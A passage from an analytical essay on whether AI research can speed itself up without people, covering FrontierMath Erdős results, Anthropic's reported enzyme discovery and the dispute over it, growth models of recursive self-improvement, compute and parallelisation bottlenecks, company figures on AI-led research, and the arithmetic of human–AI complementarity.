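Mathematics also challenges the second step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI agents unsolved problems in a computing environment with no network access. The agents had mathematical software, a proof checker and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers. This setup was close to a vat, and an agent still solved some of the problems. Heylighen could answer that the vat contained a library. In an earlier test on other conjectures, however, supplying the library made no difference to the results, perhaps because the models had absorbed much of the literature in training. People did contribute to the agents' ability, but they did so before the agents started work.

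This does not amount to a closed machine taking off. A proof checker supplies all the feedback that a proof needs, but to find out what an enzyme does, an agent has to get somebody, or something, to run an experiment. Heylighen's first step looks sound for questions that need an experiment. Answering them requires access to the world, which at present often means access to people.

### Unwritten know-how

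Vinding gives a more specific reason why that access would have to go through people. He argues that most of what people do in the economy isn't written down anywhere, from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading faces. People acquire such know-how through repeated trial and error, so to expand the economy, any system has to work with the people and organisations that have it.

In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala found this argument compelling but thought that progress in AI had already weakened it. Sotala wrote in 2017 that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, and that AI was rapidly getting good at that. Computers were outperforming people at recognising faces. DeepMind had improved power efficiency at Google's data centres by 15 per cent, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. Where an AI system lacked information, its owner could install more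 sensors. Sotala expected this progress to continue for several decades before machines matched people in general, and by then little of the necessary know-how would need to remain only in people's heads.

The reply has held up for know-how that leaves traces in text or pictures. Language models learned to recognise sarcasm even though nobody had written down everything that makes a sentence sound sarcastic. Sotala overestimated the difficulty in one respect, citing a rule of thumb that human-level performance takes ten million labelled examples. By 2020 GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks after seeing a handful of examples. The industrial examples have held up less well. Uber, which was trying to replace its drivers, sold its self-driving division in 2020, although Waymo now carries passengers without drivers in several American cities. Foxconn, which Sotala described as fully automating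 its factories, still had around 200,000 people at its largest iPhone plant in 2022.

The trade in expert-written tasks supports Vinding's argument, because companies would have little reason to pay physicians to spell out good practice if the internet already explained it. But each task they write also makes a little more of that know-how available to machines. His description of how people learn it, by repeated trial and error, also fits reinforcement learning. A program can fail at a coding problem a million times overnight without doing harm, but nobody would let it fail that often on an oil rig. His argument is therefore strongest for physical work where practice is slow or dangerous and simulation is poor.

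### The enzyme system

A discovery in biology seems like a good test of what a machine adds, because it can be new to everyone. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

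The scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 candidates, identified 3,500 promising systems and examined the best 20 closely. Next to the gene for one enzyme, an agent found a row of repeated DNA sequences and a gene for an unknown protein. In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeats about 200 letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, also has regular repeats. The company named the discovery ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

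People contributed a good deal before the search began. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that researchers published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but did not describe the repeats or the neighbouring gene. People also did all the experiments afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic first found small RNA molecules from the repeats in another laboratory's 2022 data, then produced them in *E. coli*. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody at the company knows what the system does.

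On Anthropic's account, the machine's own contribution was to choose which leads to follow and to notice the repeats. That contribution is useful because, as Yoon and colleagues explain, ordinary software finds only the features it has instructions to look for, and experts can't read billions of sequences. The find was also lucky. Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the search ten more times without finding the repeats again. In another test, the company gave seven models the relevant sequences directly. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats at least 90 per cent of the time. When it was in files alongside a set of analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32 per cent, and in many of those attempts the model never read enough raw DNA to see a repeat.

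Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. He had used Claude extensively and given it access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators. He suspects that Anthropic may have used this material, but he has no proof and thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the agents towards them with prepared data.

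Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. Ten further searches failed to repeat the finding, which counts slightly against both of his theories. If the model had memorised the finding, or someone had arranged the data to reveal it, at least one of those searches should probably have succeeded. But that evidence also comes from Anthropic, and an outsider would need the training data and the full record of the search to settle the matter.

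The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read it before publication and called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Dimitri Perrin of Queensland University of Technology was less enthusiastic, noting that the enzyme was already known and that only the suspicion that it belongs to a larger system is new. Mestre's complaint is some of the best outside support for the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding". If he is right, two groups saw the same thing. His own work is unpublished, so it is as hard for outsiders to check whether he was first as it is to check how autonomously Claude worked.

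In the same week, a group that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. The group's model had learned only from DNA, not from human writing, although people had collected and sequenced that DNA.

### The Erdős problems

AI ability is easier to test in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI companies have announced solutions to several of them. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that such announcements are hard to judge. Companies publicise successes but not failures, and outsiders rarely know the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the answer was already in the literature.

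Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős problems, designed their test to address these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques.

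Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

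| Problem | Question, roughly | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if all its finite parts are very nearly two-colourable? | Not if "nearly" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
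| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from $n$ whole numbers involve far more than $\log n$ different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every branching pattern of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can every fractional power from 1 up to 2 describe how many links a network may have before it must contain some two-sided pattern? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

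The first problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two subsets of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest always stays above some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a fraction one picks, some set has a largest number below that fraction of $2^n$.

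Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". Getting the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all the attempts, most of which failed. The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a correct argument in Lean can be very laborious. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

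The count had risen to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions appeared in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Others can check a Lean proof without trusting the company that produced it, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much help the model had. The later solutions are therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than the five from Epoch's own attempts.

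For those five, the checking program confirmed that each proof establishes the formal statement, and Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch had formalised with AI. No solution was known when the test began, so Astra cannot have copied one whole. It is less clear whether the proofs contain important new ideas. Bloom calls the proof of problem 548 surprisingly short and elegant, but says that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested any of the five. An old problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, but even then Astra would have found a change that mathematicians had missed.

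People supplied the conjectures, the proof language and most of the underlying mathematics, but did not help during the attempts. They also decided which questions were worth asking, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. Absolute Zero's model invents its own problems, but its reward depends on how difficult they are, not on whether anyone finds them interesting.

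## Can AI research speed itself up without people?

Unlike proving an Erdős conjecture, finding a better way to train AI systems might make a machine better at finding the next one. This is the loop Good had in mind. In 2010 the software engineer and writer Ramez Naam argued that such a loop had been running for years without an explosion.

Naam's example was the chip company Intel, and Vinding quotes it at length. Intel's engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Faster chips let them run more detailed simulations, and let the design software take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project. Naam called such companies superintelligences, in the collective sense, because they advance technology in ways that no unaided individual could. Intel also improves itself, but in percentage terms, it and most other large technology companies grew more slowly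 as they got bigger. Growth in Google's revenue, staff and stock of servers was slowing too. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful but tends to run into negative feedback, in both markets and nature.

Vinding extends the point to the whole economy. Even a company like Intel depends entirely on the rest of the world's industry and adds only modestly to it. He expects hardware and energy to hold back automated programmers, however many there are, so he treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as the question of whether the economy can. He thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason to doubt that it can.

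Sales growth is a poor measure of what a company's products can do, since a firm may run out of customers. Intel's chips kept improving at a remarkable rate for decades, but this gives little support to the case for an explosion, because the pace only held steady while the industry gained far better computers and many more people. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

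The usual reply to Naam is that Intel never automated its engineers. Better chips made each engineer more productive, but the company still had to find, hire and train any new ones. If chips could do an engineer's whole job, every improvement in chips would also enlarge the research staff. This is a real difference, but whether the larger staff would be enough to speed up research depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

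### The growth model

Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, for instance how much useful work a system gets out of a given chip, and let $E$ be the research effort that goes into raising it. In suitable units, $A$ grows at the rate

$$g = A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

- $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. It plays the part of recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula.
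- $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.

As long as people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Doubling $A$ lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate becomes

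$$g = A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Take $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose that the first doubling of $A$ takes a year:

| | $\lambda = 0.75$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten, about a thousandfold increase | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

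In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years, as in Hutter's series. The right-hand column shows progress that never stops, but each step takes longer than the last.

No people work in either column, so doing without people is not the same as speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It calls AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. It calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. The right-hand column is the case that Good's argument failed to rule out.

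The popular term "recursive self-improvement" blurs this distinction. Two of the paper's authors, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, point out in a research note (METR, 2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without any help. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the vocabulary since Good and finds that writers coined most of the terms and never used them again.

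### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$ directly, but the ratio between them leaves a trace in past growth. If technology has grown at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grew at a rate $g_E$, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E},$$

and a ratio above 1 means that research by machines on fixed hardware would accelerate.

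Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025, uses a ratio of this kind. In the same year Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made their own estimate, as did Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Computer chess has the best data, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, because the developers of the Stockfish engine work in the open. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets these results beside a new one:

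| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several estimates of software progress | None | 1–4 |

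Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1 and most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't settle which column we would be in. Erdil and colleagues also found that the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by another overestimates the returns for computer chess, probably by a lot.

The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips that researchers use for experiments, and take research inputs to be tripling every year. Putting that figure in the denominator would lower Tadepalli's ratio to 0.84, and progress would slow down.

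Tadepalli also objects that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to a good one. It implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for its tasks, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

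In this model, the share of AI research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and researchers concentrate on the tasks that remain. An intelligence explosion can still happen. People might therefore remain necessary throughout it, which neither account of the singularity would lead us to expect.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a person. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 draws.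 He warns that this share is not a probability. It was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. The capability figure seems less secure to me than its distance from 1 suggests, because it depends on the assumptions that an AI laboratory's work has a similar mix of short and long tasks to METR's 96 test tasks, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for a machine. Deciding which project to drop may take a senior researcher only ten minutes but still be hard for a machine.

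### Bottlenecks

Whatever AI can't yet do sets a limit on the rest, by the same arithmetic that applied to Licklider's clerical hours and to the person who approves each of an agent's steps. If machines do a share $f$ of the work 100 times as fast and the remainder takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/100}.$$

| Share of the work sped up | Overall speed-up at 100 times | Overall speed-up if that share took no time |
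|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

When machines do 95 per cent of the work, making them another ten times faster raises the total speedup only from 16.8 to 19.6. Raising their share to 99 per cent instead would triple the original 16.8. The work people still have to do is therefore a better guide to whether research will accelerate than how fast the machines do their part.

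Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the setting of research directions at a single-digit percentage of the work, and argues that acceleration would still compound even if its model Claude never acquires good research judgment. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. If setting directions takes 5 per cent of the time and stays with people, research can become at most 20 times as fast. This would be an extraordinary but one-time gain. For the speed-up to keep compounding, the human share of the work would have to keep shrinking.

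Progress can also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI system that improves one of two necessary algorithms but not the other. If the total computation is the sum of what the two algorithms use, it stops falling once the first uses almost none. Some kinds of improvement are also limited. Code that already uses a chip at half its theoretical capacity can only become twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with faster code, and least where it takes many, as with a new design for the whole model.

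For the same reason, AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, suspects that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. This is a more careful version of Heylighen's argument about the closed machine. If Reed is right, an AI system could still speed up its own training inside a data centre, where there are plenty of problems about training to work on, but it would probably learn little about other work, such as running a hospital.

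### Researchers without chips

An AI company has to train models to test most ideas about AI, and training takes chips. So even an unlimited supply of automated researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. Suppose that a laboratory starts with one unit of computing power $K$ and one unit of research labour $L$. If the two are poor substitutes, its research effort might be

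$$E = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}.$$

With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, effort rises from 1 to 1.98. With infinitely many researchers it would reach 2 and no more. If the two replace each other easily, the formula might instead be

$$E = \left(\frac{\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}}{2}\right)^2.$$

With the second formula, the same hundredfold increase in labour raises effort to about 30, and effort has no ceiling. Economists describe the difference by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the first formula and 2 in the second. When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps the gain from adding researchers.

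Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which implies a high elasticity. The estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that a researcher needs experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, rather than a fixed amount of computing. The best models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. With experiments as the unit, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of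 zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore give opposite answers, and the observations are rough. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI put about 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. An error of that size would not matter if it were the same in every observation. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly, because the assumption holds the number of large experiments nearly constant from the start.

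Arguments from how research works don't settle the matter either. A clever researcher can get more out of each chip by choosing experiments well and running small ones whose results carry over to large models. If AI systems became much better than people at predicting large models from small ones, they would need fewer large experiments, but someone would still have to train the large model eventually. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, research on fixed hardware explodes only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

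Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips may invent algorithms that it can't put to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more chips, and might find others if the supply stopped growing.

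Automated researchers could be held back by how well they can work in parallel, as well as by a shortage of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. In the growth model above, however, enough effort can produce any rate of progress. Trammell adds a limit that depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, which is everything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, from accurate simulators to software that coordinates teams of agents.

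What happens then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, the result is an explosion, as in the simple model. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

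Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people at first, because new copies can start with everything the old ones know. But the copies also share the same biases, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Identical copies caused the same problem in Henrich's model. The 438-fold workforce in the earlier example would therefore probably do much less than 438 times the research.

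### Letting the economy back in

Holding the number of chips fixed helps isolate the software loop, but companies buy more chips every year, partly with money earned from AI. Vinding's question about the economy therefore still matters, and economists have begun to model it formally. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect research in different sectors, so that better software can help chip designers and better chips can help programmers. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

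In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This answers Vinding better than any result about software alone could, because several weak feedback loops may add up to a strong one. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, which is the point in dispute.

Feedback loops that run through the economy are also slower than those that run through software, and Naam's negative feedback has more chances to dampen them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies may have trouble raising money if each new generation of models costs several times as much as the last while the economy grows by a few per cent.

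### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on AI's part in AI research comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic has published the most, and every figure in this table is its own:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | People directed and reviewed much of it |
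| Lines of code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain |
| Research staff's estimate of their output with Claude | What they would do without AI | About 4 times that in March 2026 | The median guess of 130 employees, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat high |
| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26%, six months before | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judges success |
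| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the test in advance |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic used its own models for the ratings |

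The training program is the clearest case of machines outdoing people, since Anthropic says that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best on this kind of task, which has a fixed goal and results that can be checked quickly with few resources. The next-step comparison tests judgment, which matters more here, but its sample favours Claude because it was drawn from moments when people were about to make a mistake. A model that beats people 64 per cent of the time at those moments may do much worse at others. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number.

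The figure of 26 per cent for work that Claude leads comes from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. Tadepalli explains that the company sorted its research and development on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far each is automated. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads". Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining 74 per cent includes the tasks that delay all the others.

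In an experiment that went further than programming, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells.

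Anthropic expects human review to limit the pace of its own work if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company already has Claude do part of the reviewing. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so automated review is still some way from replacing human reviewers.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

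In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, which seems right, because computing is expensive and OpenAI has other uses for it. But OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so it might have risen only from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent.

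Outside evidence is more limited and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who came up with the questions rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, and researchers may be especially critical when a machine answers their own question. Still, the findings match Anthropic's account of its own work, in which Claude is strong at carrying out plans but weaker at judging which ones are worth pursuing.

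Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software more generally, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. They found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. The bottleneck formula would give the same 30 per cent rise in releases if writing code were about 36 per cent of the work behind each one and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. The study isn't about AI laboratories, but it is a good reason not to read Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code as eightfold progress.

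### Has AI progress accelerated?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Across past models, one more point on the index has gone with about 15 per cent more computing in training. Better algorithms that save the same amount should have the same effect.
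2. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so the ratio of returns is about 1. After a 15 per cent gain in efficiency, keeping up the pace takes 15 per cent more research effort.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they spread the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 per cent per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even lower.

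This is the best available attempt to combine the evidence, but it averages over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 19 per cent a point, which would already put the loop above the threshold. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the score of another. In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

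Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. Its staff could still be getting four times as much done, because by the bottleneck formula, a fourfold speed-up doubles the overall pace only if it applies to at least two thirds of the work. Waiting for training runs could easily take up more than the other third.

In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks as flat. His 2010 argument about Intel was open to the reply that the companies it relied on had only human researchers. That reply is weaker against the new essay, which is about companies that are trying to automate their researchers' work. Those companies might answer that they have only just begun.

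The lack of a visible acceleration is only limited evidence against AI research speeding itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case leads to more than one other. For AI, the number compares the strength of the feedback from better AI to AI research with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, just as an epidemic starts with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example when companies keep buying more chips.

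Forecasters have tended to consider a sharp acceleration unlikely. In a study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with a strong record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He and the forecasters could all be right, because AI systems could build their successors without human help even if each successor took longer to build than the last.

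## Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

A person working with an AI system may do better than before but still worse than the system alone. Many experiments measure only whether the person improved. The comparison with the system alone matters more here, because an organisation that cares only about results has no reason to keep a person who makes them worse.

Complementarity means that a human–AI team, a person and an AI system working on one task, does better than either does alone. If the team does better than the person alone but not the AI alone, the AI has helped the person, but there is no complementarity.

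With older tools, help and complementarity went together. Fulbright (2022), in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, gave students ten minutes to think of ways to stop shattered clay targets from harming the grass on a shooting range. Some also got a list of hints, such as applying the opposite of the obvious idea. The hints made students 74 per cent better at producing the kind of solution he had chosen in advance. A list of hints solves nothing by itself, so if it helps, the student and the list together do better than either alone, as with Engelbart's pencil. A tool can help without complementarity only when it can do the whole task itself.

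Fulbright also proposes an "augmentation factor", the machine's cognitive work divided by the person's. It rises without limit as the person does less, so someone who contributes almost nothing counts as the most augmented.

### When an override pays

Suppose that an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person checks every answer and overrides ten. Four of these overrides rescue an error, five spoil a correct answer, and one replaces a wrong answer with another wrong answer. The team scores

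$$90 + 4 - 5 = 89.$$

A person who would score 75 alone can score much higher with an AI's help and still do slightly worse than the AI would alone.

A person and an AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil. This depends on who is right more often when the two disagree, not on who is better overall. In the ten disputed cases here, the AI was right five times and the person four times. A much weaker partner can therefore improve the result if they know where the AI tends to fail, and an expert who doesn't know this can make it worse.

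Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $R$ the share of its errors that the person rescues, and $S$ the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team's score is then

$$a + (1-a)R - aS,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{R}{S} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The person in the example rescues 4 of 10 errors and spoils 5 of 90 correct answers, so $R/S$ is 7.2. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to be more than 9. The table shows what happens if the same person checks better and worse systems, with $R$ and $S$ unchanged:

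| AI alone | $R/S$ needed for a gain | Team with this person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 72.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 83.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.0% |
| 99% | 99 | 93.9% |

The person is as skilled in the last row as in the first, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to rescue and more correct answers to spoil. People may override a system less as they come to trust it, though someone who never overrides it adds nothing. The calculation also counts all errors equally, when saving one patient from a fatal combination of drugs may well be worth spoiling five answers where a mistake would do no harm.

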